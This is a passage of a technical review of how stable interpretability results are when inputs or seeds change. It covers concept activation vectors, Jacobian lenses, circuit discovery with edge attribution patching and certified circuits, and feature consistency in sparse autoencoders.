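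Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much a concept activation vector changes when the researcher draws new random examples. They proved that, under some technical conditions, the vector's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They also varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 vectors at each size, and repeated the experiment ten times. The 1/N pattern appeared for image, text, tabular and multimodal models, and for vectors computed with several types of classifier or as differences of means.

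Their theory holds the concept examples fixed. For a difference of means over n concept examples and N random ones, the full sampling variance is

tr(Σ_concept)/n + tr(Σ_random)/N

and drawing new random examples changes only the second term. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a concept in Broden, a widely used image dataset, has about 50 examples on average. With 50 concept images, 300 random images and equal scatter in the two groups, the second term is a seventh of the total. As N grows, repeated runs give almost identical vectors, while the error from having only 50 striped images stays as large as before.

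Conclusions drawn from a concept vector can vary even when the vector itself is stable. Researchers often use these vectors to compute a TCAV score, the share of images in a class for which a small step along the vector would raise the network's score for that class. For example, a TCAV score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that the step would raise the "zebra" score for 90% of zebra images. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N increases. The TCAV score depends only on whether the step raises or lowers each image's class score, and when that effect is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can reverse it. Averaging TCAV scores from several independent runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

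Changing the source of the examples is a harder test than drawing more from the same source. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that vectors for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they are computed from different datasets. Sampling error could explain part of the difference.

Said and colleagues allowed for this with the attenuation formula. They had messages that native speakers wrote in Hausa and Yoruba, as well as human and machine translations of English messages on the same topics. In the mid-sized Gemma model, the directions from native and machine-translated Hausa had a cosine of 0.576. If both sources shared one underlying direction, the formula would predict a cosine of about 0.819, given the reliabilities of the two estimates. This was one of seven comparisons with machine translation, out of fifteen, in which the 95%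 interval for the gap excluded zero. In these seven cases, the two kinds of text probably yield different directions, although the formula's assumptions may not hold for activations.

Said and colleagues also translated the native messages into English and back. The directions from these texts matched the native ones better than the formula predicts in all fifteen comparisons. In the Hausa example, the cosine was 0.926, compared with a predicted 0.856. The two sets of messages derive from the same sentences, so their errors are similar, and their close agreement does not independently confirm the direction.

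### Jacobians averaged over prompts

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) produces a list of words for an activation at an intermediate layer. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2026 to find concepts that a language model is in a position to mention, even if it never does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the Jacobian ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t), which relates the activation at layer ℓ and token position t to the final layer's activation at position t′. They average it:

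J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ, normalises the result, and applies the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues compute the J-lens by averaging Jacobians across 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Their reason is that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to mention a concept with the way that prompt uses it. Averaging is meant to keep the general part. When researchers estimate a sentiment direction, averaging over more pairs only reduces the error, but in the J-lens averaging also defines the quantity they are trying to estimate.

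In an appendix, they varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how highly the lens ranked concepts that the model needed for an intermediate step but did not state, and how much the output changed when they removed the corresponding directions. Ten prompts were enough to beat two older methods: the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to intermediate activations, and the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction. More prompts improved the results modestly. These results don't show whether the directions stay the same, because two lenses from different sets of prompts could perform equally well and still assign different directions to many words. Detecting such differences would require comparing the lenses' vectors directly.

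*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) comes somewhat closer to such a comparison. It fits a lens of this type to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text, using 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. For each lens, it measures how similar the word directions in each layer are to those in every other layer. Even one prompt shows a broad contrast between early and late layers, and the pattern at 100 prompts closely resembles the one at 1,000. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the overall arrangement of sets of vectors and ignores rotations. The result is therefore evidence that the relationship between layers is repeatable, but the direction for any given word could still differ from one lens to another.

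### Stability that comes from the averaging

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive this averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they write the strength of its effect through the averaged Jacobian J as a product:

|Jv| = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small step along v has on the final layer. The lag coherence ρ_τ is close to 1 if the effect is similar at all later token positions, and falls if effects at different positions cancel. The context coherence ρ_c measures the same kind of similarity across prompts. The directions for which the product of these three quantities is largest dominate the lens.

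Suppose that two directions affect the output equally strongly in every prompt. A step along the first always has the same effect, while a step along the second has one effect in half of the prompts and the exact opposite in the other half, perhaps because a word such as "not" reverses its role. The model relies on both directions equally, but the second has a context coherence of zero and almost vanishes from the average. The same would happen with any other large set of prompts, so lenses from two halves of the data would agree almost perfectly, and both would miss the second direction.

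Averages over separate sets of prompts can agree closely even when a direction's effects vary greatly from prompt to prompt. If a direction has ρ_c = 0.2, four fifths of its effect cancels across prompts. If the effect also has the same size in every prompt, the effects in two random prompts have an average cosine of 0.04. By the formula for the expected cosine, averages over two separate sets of ten prompts would then have a cosine of about 0.29, and averages over two sets of 500 would have a cosine of about 0.95. The higher agreement comes from averaging over more prompts, so it isn't evidence that the direction has similar effects in each prompt.

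The average can also differ from every Jacobian that went into it. Ostrow and colleagues show this with matrices that each strongly amplify some directions and weaken others. In a two-dimensional version, the Jacobians for half the prompts multiply the first direction by 1 and the second by 0.1, and the Jacobians for the other half do the reverse. The average multiplies both directions by 0.55, so it has no preferred direction, although every individual Jacobian has one. Adding more prompts would only make the estimate of 0.55 more precise. Ostrow and colleagues also computed 768 Jacobians from each of four open language models and found that the averages differed visibly from the individual matrices.

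A direction can also be prominent in the lens but explain little of the variance in that layer's activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the share explained by a direction the averaging selects can be arbitrarily small. In their counterexample, one direction has a consistent effect and the other has effects that cancel out in the average, so the lens contains only the first. The Jacobians do not depend on how much the activations vary, so the activations can have a hundred times as much variance along the second direction without changing the lens. The lens's only direction then explains about 1% of the variance. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that their lens never captures more than a tenth of the total variance in the activations.

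There is limited evidence that real language models behave as the theory predicts. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained to predict sequences from three hidden quantities, whose properties they could set separately. To vary context coherence, they made the tokens show a quantity either as it was or inverted, and used the preceding token to indicate which. The lens ranked the three quantities in the predicted order. However, one quantity's coherence should have been zero but was much higher in the transformer, which suggests that training may favour representations that work the same way across contexts. If larger models share this tendency, less would cancel in their lenses.

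A J-lens is therefore stable partly because averaging removes whatever depends on the prompt, and what remains tends to reappear in a new sample. This suits the method's purpose, which was to identify the model's general disposition to mention a concept. But it makes split-half agreement weak evidence that the lens describes what the model does on any particular prompt. In the extreme case, the readouts may be the same for every prompt, as they were on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

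### Choices that more inputs do not test

A Jacobian lens for images gives the most direct measurements of agreement between samples, and also shows what those measurements leave out. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) aims to predict how different two images look to people. It uses DINOv2-S, an image network trained without human ratings, and looks for the directions in an early layer that most affect the network's final output. To find them, it averages JᵀJ over 100 images, where J is the Jacobian from an early activation to the output, and keeps the 64 strongest of 384 directions. Multiplying J by its transpose squares the effects before averaging, so opposite effects cannot cancel as they do in the J-lens.

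Saini and colleagues compare two of these lenses by computing the overlap between the 64-dimensional spaces the lenses span. Identical spaces score 1, and random ones average 64/384, or about 0.17.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 10 images against the full 100 | 0.877 |
| 50 images against the full 100, for two disjoint halves | 0.935–0.963 |
| One image against the full lens (median) | 0.72 |
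| Next layer as the output target, against the final output | 0.510 |

The scores for the two halves somewhat overstate the agreement between independent samples, because Saini and colleagues compared each half with the full set that contains it, not with the other half. Still, the single-image result suggests that much of this stability was there before any averaging over images. An overlap of 0.72 is far above chance and about the same as the 0.69 between two lenses fitted to the *same* image by different methods.

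Changing the output target had a much bigger effect than changing the images. When Saini and colleagues measured how the early activations influenced the next layer instead of the final output, the overlap fell to 0.510. The resulting distances also matched human ratings less well, and the average correlation on two datasets fell from 0.913 to about 0.88. Using either half of the images instead of the full set had changed that correlation by no more than 0.0004.

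Each set of choices defines its own target, the component that the method would return with unlimited inputs. Agreement across samples measures how close the estimates are to that target, so it can't reveal how much the target depends on the choices. With more images, the lens for the next layer and the lens for the final output would each become stable, but they would still differ from each other. Similarly, for the moral directions, Reblitz-Richardson found in one comparison that the average cosine between the six categories was 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences of means. How separate the categories appear therefore depends heavily on a choice that the bootstrap held fixed.

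Agreement across samples is still useful when different methods give different results, because it helps rule out sampling error as the explanation. A cosine of 0.5 between two noisy sentiment directions might be due to noise alone, but an overlap of 0.51 between two lenses that each barely change with new images points to a real difference. Whether that difference is a problem depends on the research question. Influence on the next layer differs from influence on the final output, and a researcher interested in perception has a reason to prefer the second. The research question is less help in choosing between probe weights and differences of means, since researchers use both to find the direction for the same concept.

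## Does the same circuit come back from a different sample of inputs?

Any change to a circuit from one sample to another adds or removes whole edges, whereas a concept direction changes smoothly and can differ only slightly between two halves of a dataset.

### From edge scores to a circuit

To compute exact importance scores, a researcher has to replace an edge's value with its value from an altered input x′ and rerun the network, once for every edge and every pair of inputs. GPT-2 small, the model circuit researchers use most often, has 32,491 edges, so 100 pairs would take more than three million runs.

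Most researchers therefore approximate the score. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the edge's activation between the two inputs by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to that activation. This scores all edges in a few passes through the network. The gradient can change between x and x′, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages it over several points between them. Researchers then average the scores, keep the highest-ranking edges, and usually remove any that no longer connect to the rest. An edge that drops below the cut-off can therefore cause other edges to be removed.

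Méloux and colleagues measured how much edge scores vary from one input to the next in GPT-2 small. With exact scores, the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the edge's mean score. With EAP, which approximates these scores, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

The averages can still be reliable despite this variation. Suppose the cut-off is 1.00, the researcher averages over 100 inputs, and each edge's standard deviation equals its mean. An edge with a true mean of 1.50 then clears the cut-off in almost every sample. An edge with a true mean of 1.05 clears it in about 68% of samples, so two independent samples agree on whether to include it only 57% of the time. With 1,000 inputs per sample, they would agree 88% of the time. The circuit's stability therefore depends on both the noise in each score and the number of edges near the cut-off.

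### Reading a Jaccard index

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index J, the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either. It is lower than the share of edges in common. If two circuits have 25 edges each and share 18, then 7 edges in each are unmatched, the two circuits contain 32 different edges between them, and J = 18/32 = 0.56. Each circuit nevertheless has 72% of its edges in the other. For circuits of equal size, the conversion is

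share in common = 2J / (1 + J)

This matches the form of the Spearman–Brown formula only by coincidence. It converts between two measures of the same overlap and can't be used to predict anything about larger samples.

Circuit size affects J in several ways. If one circuit has 10 edges and another has 20, J cannot exceed 0.5, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. A single edge also changes J more in a small circuit. Replacing one edge out of 7 lowers J to 0.75, while replacing one out of 20 lowers it only to 0.90. The J expected by chance also rises with circuit size. It is about 0.005 for two random circuits that each contain 1% of a network's edges, and about 0.11 if they each contain 20%.

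### Three models under the bootstrap

Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG on three standard tasks, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. In subject-verb agreement, the model must choose a singular or plural verb. In indirect object identification, it must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with the name "Anna". In Greater-Than, it must complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year.

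The whole discovery procedure was run on each of 100 bootstrap samples per dataset. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit gives a different answer from the full model.

| Task | Model | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
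| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Across these eight rows, the Jaccard index averages 0.561 and the circuit error averages 0.440. The perfect score for GPT-2 small is probably trivial, because the same method returned a single-edge circuit for that task in a separate comparison. Without that row, the average Jaccard index falls to 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and only the row with the perfect score reaches it.

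The Llama circuits are less stable than those of GPT-2 small on both tasks where a comparison is possible. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that circuit discovery becomes harder in larger models. They may be right, but the models also differ in architecture and training data, and the circuits differ in size. In the same separate comparison, the circuit for indirect objects had 20 edges in GPT-2 small and 7 in each Llama model, so an edge that passes or misses the cut-off by chance changes a larger share of a Llama circuit.

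A more stable circuit can also be less faithful to the full model in these results. In the Llama models, the agreement circuits are about twice as stable as the Greater-Than circuits, but they contradict the full model on at least three quarters of inputs, compared with about a fifth for the Greater-Than circuits.

Circuits can also share a stable core of edges when their average Jaccard index is low. The index gives all edges equal weight, so it can't distinguish circuits that share a core and differ elsewhere from circuits that differ throughout. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the resampling scheme and several settings of the method at once, which gave 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The most common edge was in 92% of the circuits, but only a handful were in more than 80%.

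### Why new prompts gave steadier circuits

Besides the bootstrap, Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets for each task and, separately, paraphrased the prompts. Both gave more stable circuits than the bootstrap. The published averages aren't quite comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, the task on which the Llama circuits have their highest errors. So the table also gives averages over the five combinations of model and task common to all three tests.

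| What changed | Jaccard, all combinations | Jaccard, shared five | Error, all combinations | Error, shared five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. However, bootstrap scores are normally higher than scores from fresh samples of the same size, and here they were lower. It is also hard to explain by resampling alone why the mean circuit error for indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 under the bootstrap but 0.15 with new datasets. The conditions probably differed in something else, such as the size or make-up of the datasets, which may explain the higher scores with new datasets.

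### A more stable way to score edges

Some of the instability comes from the scoring formula. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient. This can give a wrong score when the activation changes quickly at points where the output hardly responds to it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes CEAP, which multiplies each small change in activation by the gradient at that point and adds up the products.

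In a counterexample from Wu and colleagues, the input moves from x to x′ in three equal steps. The activation of edge A rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. Its actual contribution to the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1.67 by the average gradient of 0.67 and gets 1.11. The activation of edge B rises by 1 at each step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so EAP-IG and CEAP both score it 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although B contributes more. They prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. Real networks are more complicated, but the residual stream is a sum of this kind.

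One experiment compared CEAP with EAP-IG on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks. It compared the circuits found from four subsets of 1,000 examples, drawn from a pool of about 10,000, keeping different sentence templates apart. At a given circuit size, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's, and often more stable.

A method that returned the same edges for every task would have a perfect stability score of 1, so higher stability alone would not make CEAP better. Wu and colleagues therefore also checked faithfulness and found no consistent difference between the two methods. This suggests that CEAP removes some noise from the selection of edges without selecting irrelevant ones. Its higher stability is then a reason to prefer it, even without a consistent gain in faithfulness.

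### Different templates, different circuits

Circuits still varied between sentence templates when the scoring was better. Wu and colleagues identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, which covered the same task in different templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. If noise were the main cause of the variation, circuits within a group should have differed too.

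In one case, the circuit from a prompt beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" pushed the model towards the wrong form of the verb when used on a prompt of the form "The teachers the parents". The circuits for the two prompts had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, about ten times the chance level for circuits of that size, so an overlap far above chance doesn't guarantee that two circuits do the same thing.

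The templates may also differ in more than wording. In some, the researchers changed the first noun of the sentence, and in others they changed the noun just before the missing verb. The model may need different edges to carry a noun's grammatical number across several words than to pass it to the next word. If so, the label "subject-verb agreement" may cover two problems that the network solves separately.

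Mixing templates can make circuits unstable even when every score is exact. Suppose a dataset is drawn equally from templates A and B, and the model uses ten edges for A and ten others for B. Each edge scores 1 on its own template and 0 on the other. A researcher who keeps the top ten edges gets the A circuit when the sample contains more A prompts and the B circuit when it contains more B prompts. Two samples then agree either completely or not at all, and the average Jaccard index is about 0.5. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because one template will nearly always have a slight majority.

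If the researcher keeps twenty edges instead, every sample gives the same circuit and the index is 1, even though no single prompt uses all twenty edges. A mixture can therefore score low or high depending on where the researcher sets the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues found that the Jaccard indices for GPT-2 small sometimes clustered around several values instead of one. They mention two possible causes: a few borderline edges, or several circuits that fit the task equally well. A mixture of templates would also produce this pattern. A researcher can test for this by extracting circuits separately for each template. If agreement is much higher within templates, the low overall score came from combining different mechanisms, and it reflects the network and the dataset more than a flaw in the method.

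Different templates gave almost disjoint circuits in one study, while paraphrasing gave a Jaccard index of about 0.80 in the study by Méloux and colleagues. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the latter study compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Two averages over similar mixtures of prompts can agree even if individual prompts use different edges.

Circuits from different templates can be more alike than this. Wu and colleagues also studied models that write Python code and have to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In an ordinary model, the average Jaccard index between templates was 0.37, for circuits containing about 5% of all edges. They also tested sparse models, which are trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping that these would use one compact circuit for every template. In the sparse model whose performance was closest to the ordinary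 model's, the average was 0.31.

### Repeatable edges that do not reproduce the behaviour

A circuit can be clearly more repeatable than chance and still explain almost none of the behaviour. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) found this while studying language models that grade texts, a common way to evaluate other models' output. They looked for the edges behind the grades across five open models and five tasks, using a variant of EAP that also follows edges from one token position to another.

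To test faithfulness, they gave the model an altered prompt that should receive a different rating, then restored the highest-ranking edges to their original values and measured how much of the difference in rating this recovered. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference.

Google's Gemma-3-12B was an exception on two tasks, rating restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and judging chatbot answers from the RewardBench dataset. Circuits from two halves of the data had a Jaccard index of 0.224 for Yelp and 0.256 for RewardBench, compared with 0.005 to 0.068 for random edges. But restoring 200 edges recovered almost none of the difference in rating.

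Feldhus and colleagues call these edges stable because their overlap is well above chance. But by the conversion above, the two halves share only 37% and 41% of their edges. The scores are also far below 0.8, the much stricter standard that Méloux and colleagues propose for stability.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that their method can still locate repeatable edges in these cases, but that a small circuit does not account for the ratings. They treat the two tasks as a limit on their claim that judge circuits are sparse. They think Gemma-3-12B's judging is densely interwoven with other computations, and they support this with an experiment that removed the components shared by its rating and classification circuits on three other tasks. The model's accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 79% to 18%, compared with about 56% when they removed the same number of random components.

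A systematic error in the scores could also explain the result. If the gradient approximation overrates certain edges on most inputs, the circuits found from both halves of the data will include them. Only intervening on those edges can show that they have little effect.

Faithfulness scores can also be erratic. Wu and colleagues measured the difference between a circuit's effect and the full model's effect, as a proportion of the full model's effect. For one prompt, this error was 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 with a larger circuit. Errors this large typically arise when the full model's effect is close to zero, since dividing by it magnifies small differences. This problem is unlikely to explain the Gemma result, because Feldhus and colleagues excluded pairs with very small differences in rating and reported the median over the rest.

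How stable a circuit looks also depends on whether we compare its modules or the edges between them. In the larger models, Feldhus and colleagues found that circuits from different halves of the data tended to have the same attention heads and other modules but different edges. They suggest that these models have several equivalent routes through the same modules. A claim about which modules take part may therefore be repeatable even though a claim about the exact connections is not.

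### What a certified circuit guarantees

A researcher can select components for stability instead of measuring the circuit's stability afterward. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs an existing discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the data, formed by deleting each example with probability p. The procedure includes a component if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, excludes it if it is absent from more than a fraction τ, and otherwise abstains, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

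This gives a mathematical guarantee about small edits to the dataset. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all the edited examples, and then the edits make no difference. They can therefore change the share of runs that include a component by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ stays above one half as long as

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

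For image networks, Anani and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which covers one edit to a set of 50 images. For GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task, their settings covered 8 to 59 edits. Because they estimate the shares from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues prove that, after any edits within this limit, most runs will still favour the same decision for each certified component. This is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit is unchanged by such edits. With p = 0.6, one edit could lower the share of runs that include a component from 0.96 to 0.56. Most runs would still include it, but the share would be below τ, so repeating the procedure on the edited data would leave the component out. A component that narrowly missed certification could also enter the circuit.

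A guarantee that covers more edits isn't necessarily better. To cover 59 edits, Anani and colleagues deleted each prompt with probability 0.99, so a run kept one prompt out of 100 on average. The guarantee applies whatever the replacements are, including prompts for a different task. If a decision about an edge stays the same when 59 of 100 prompts are replaced with unrelated ones, it can't depend much on what is specific to the original task.

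In tests, the certified circuits were smaller than ordinary circuits and at least as accurate. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, certified circuits identified the intended class in 95% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, which were about twice as large. For digital watches, the certified components responded to dials and watch faces, while the components that the procedure left out often responded to hands and wrists. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary ones on the original tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges.

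This kind of accuracy is different from faithfulness. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, the full network classified 7% of images correctly, while the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails isn't reproducing the network's behaviour. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a pruned network that favoured that class for any image would also score well.

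The paper concludes that its circuits provably reflect the concept and not artefacts of the dataset, but this claims more than the theorem covers. Elsewhere, the paper says more carefully that the guarantees hold relative to a particular dataset and a particular kind of edit. A certified circuit could therefore also reflect a cue that appears in nearly every example, such as a wrist in photographs of watches.

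### Resampling and a change of source

The certificate covers only a limited number of edits to the dataset, so it doesn't apply when every example comes from a different source. As with directions, sampling noise lowers the overlap between circuits found from two sources, even if both sources share one circuit. A researcher therefore needs to measure the overlap between samples from the same source as well as between sources, keeping all samples the same size.

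The template results are the clearest. Circuits overlap heavily within each group and hardly at all between groups, so the difference can't be mostly noise. When Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instructions for their judging tasks, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other, which gives no sign of a separate mechanism. But where circuits from the two halves share only about 40% of their edges, a modest change would be hard to detect. Renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap noticeably further, so sampling noise is a less likely explanation for that change.

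Anani and colleagues reran their whole procedure on images from other sources. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet versions than ordinary circuits did with theirs, including on a dataset that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and poses. On ImageNet-O, the overlap varied widely between classes for both kinds of circuit. That dataset contains objects from categories the network was never trained to recognize, so a different circuit may be the correct result.

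## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features when retrained?

Concept directions, averaged Jacobians and circuits vary mainly because the inputs vary. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also vary with the random seed, even when the inputs are identical. In large SAEs, fewer than half of the features may reappear in a second training run. However, the features that don't reappear can still describe a part of activation space that every run covers.

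### Matching features between two runs

The vector φᵢ that a feature adds to the reconstruction is called its decoder vector. A second vector, the encoder vector wᵢ, determines the feature's strength αᵢ on an activation vector h:

αᵢ = f(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is a learned constant, and f sets most of the feature activations to zero. In a ReLU SAE, f replaces negative values with zero, and a term in the training loss penalises the total activation. In a TopK SAE, f keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

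Since the order of the features is arbitrary, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every feature in one run and every feature in the other, usually from the decoder vectors. They then match the features in one of two ways. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other run, even if several features end up with the same match. One-to-one assignment pairs each feature with a different one and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find.

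Suppose two runs learn three features each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, which gives a mean cosine of 0.88. One-to-one assignment has to pair A2 with B2, which lowers the mean to 0.68. The shared fraction, the proportion of features whose match reaches a threshold (usually 0.7), is 100% under nearest-neighbour matching and 67% under one-to-one assignment. In practice the choice of method has mattered little, because most features have different nearest neighbours.

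The mean cosine does not determine the shared fraction. If half of the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and half have 0.65, the mean is 0.80 and the shared fraction is 50%. If every pair has a cosine of 0.80, the mean is the same but the shared fraction is 100%.

A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is also a fairly loose standard for calling two features the same. Two features can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and still be perpendicular to each other. But chance rarely produces a match this close in a language model. Among 16,384 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, the nearest neighbour of any given vector has a cosine of about 0.14 with it.

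### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched the features twice, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

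Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count alongside the nearest-neighbour mean and the fraction of nearest neighbours above 0.7, which makes its results easier to compare with other work.

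Comparing more runs shows that features differ greatly in how often they reappear, from almost always to almost never. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of being absent from each other run, only about 1% would be absent from all eight. Adding runs reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many runs were added.

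Features without a counterpart in another run can still be easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each feature, then tested how well the explanation distinguished texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. The average accuracy was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but many features found in only one run also scored well. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation was 86.5% accurate. Its closest available partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the legal feature.

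The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features or the number active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries had found more than 90% of features in common. The Llama experiment used both a larger model and a larger dictionary than the Pythia experiment, so either could explain its low overlap.

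SAEs that start from the same random weights can also share features that they would not share if trained from different seeds. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection. Another study had successfully matched features between neighbouring layers using these SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped.

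Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment can improve), so different starting points lead to different optima. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete, universal list of the features the model uses. They suggest thinking of features as categories that can be divided further, and that different runs divide in different places.

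### A dictionary of fifteen features

Much smaller SAEs can be far more reproducible. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with only 15 features to classify the steps that models take when they reason through a problem. They trained it on the average activations within each sentence of a model's reasoning, and each feature became a category of reasoning step.

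Venhoff and colleagues retrained the SAE for one model, ORZ-7B, with five seeds and compared all ten pairs of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean similarity was 0.886. They conclude that the features depend mainly on the geometry of the activations and very little on the seed.

Venhoff and colleagues contrast this result with the 30% for Llama and attribute the difference to the small dictionary. That is plausible, since an SAE with only 15 features has to use them for the strongest patterns in the data, which leaves little room for arbitrary features. But averaging over sentences also removes a lot of detail, and the two studies used different models. The matching rule may have been looser too, because they describe a cosine threshold without the requirement that encoder and decoder matchings agree.

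The 93.3% figure also applies only to a dictionary of 15 features. Venhoff and colleagues chose this size after comparing dictionaries of 5 to 50 features by how clear, complete and distinct the categories were. A dictionary of 10 features might be just as reproducible but divide the same reasoning steps differently.

### The case for treating consistency as a standard test

Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic about SAEs in general. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they argue that researchers should report consistency across seeds alongside reconstruction quality and sparsity, and that high consistency is attainable. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, they called consistency an "essential evaluation criterion". In the later version, they accept that a one-off study may have better uses for its computing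 budget, but say that it should then list the lack of a consistency test as a limitation.

The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient is the mean absolute cosine similarity between the decoder vectors of two dictionaries, after each feature in one is matched to a single feature in the other. Despite its name, it compares the features' directions, not their activations. A score of 1 means that the two dictionaries are identical except for the order, scale and sign of their features.

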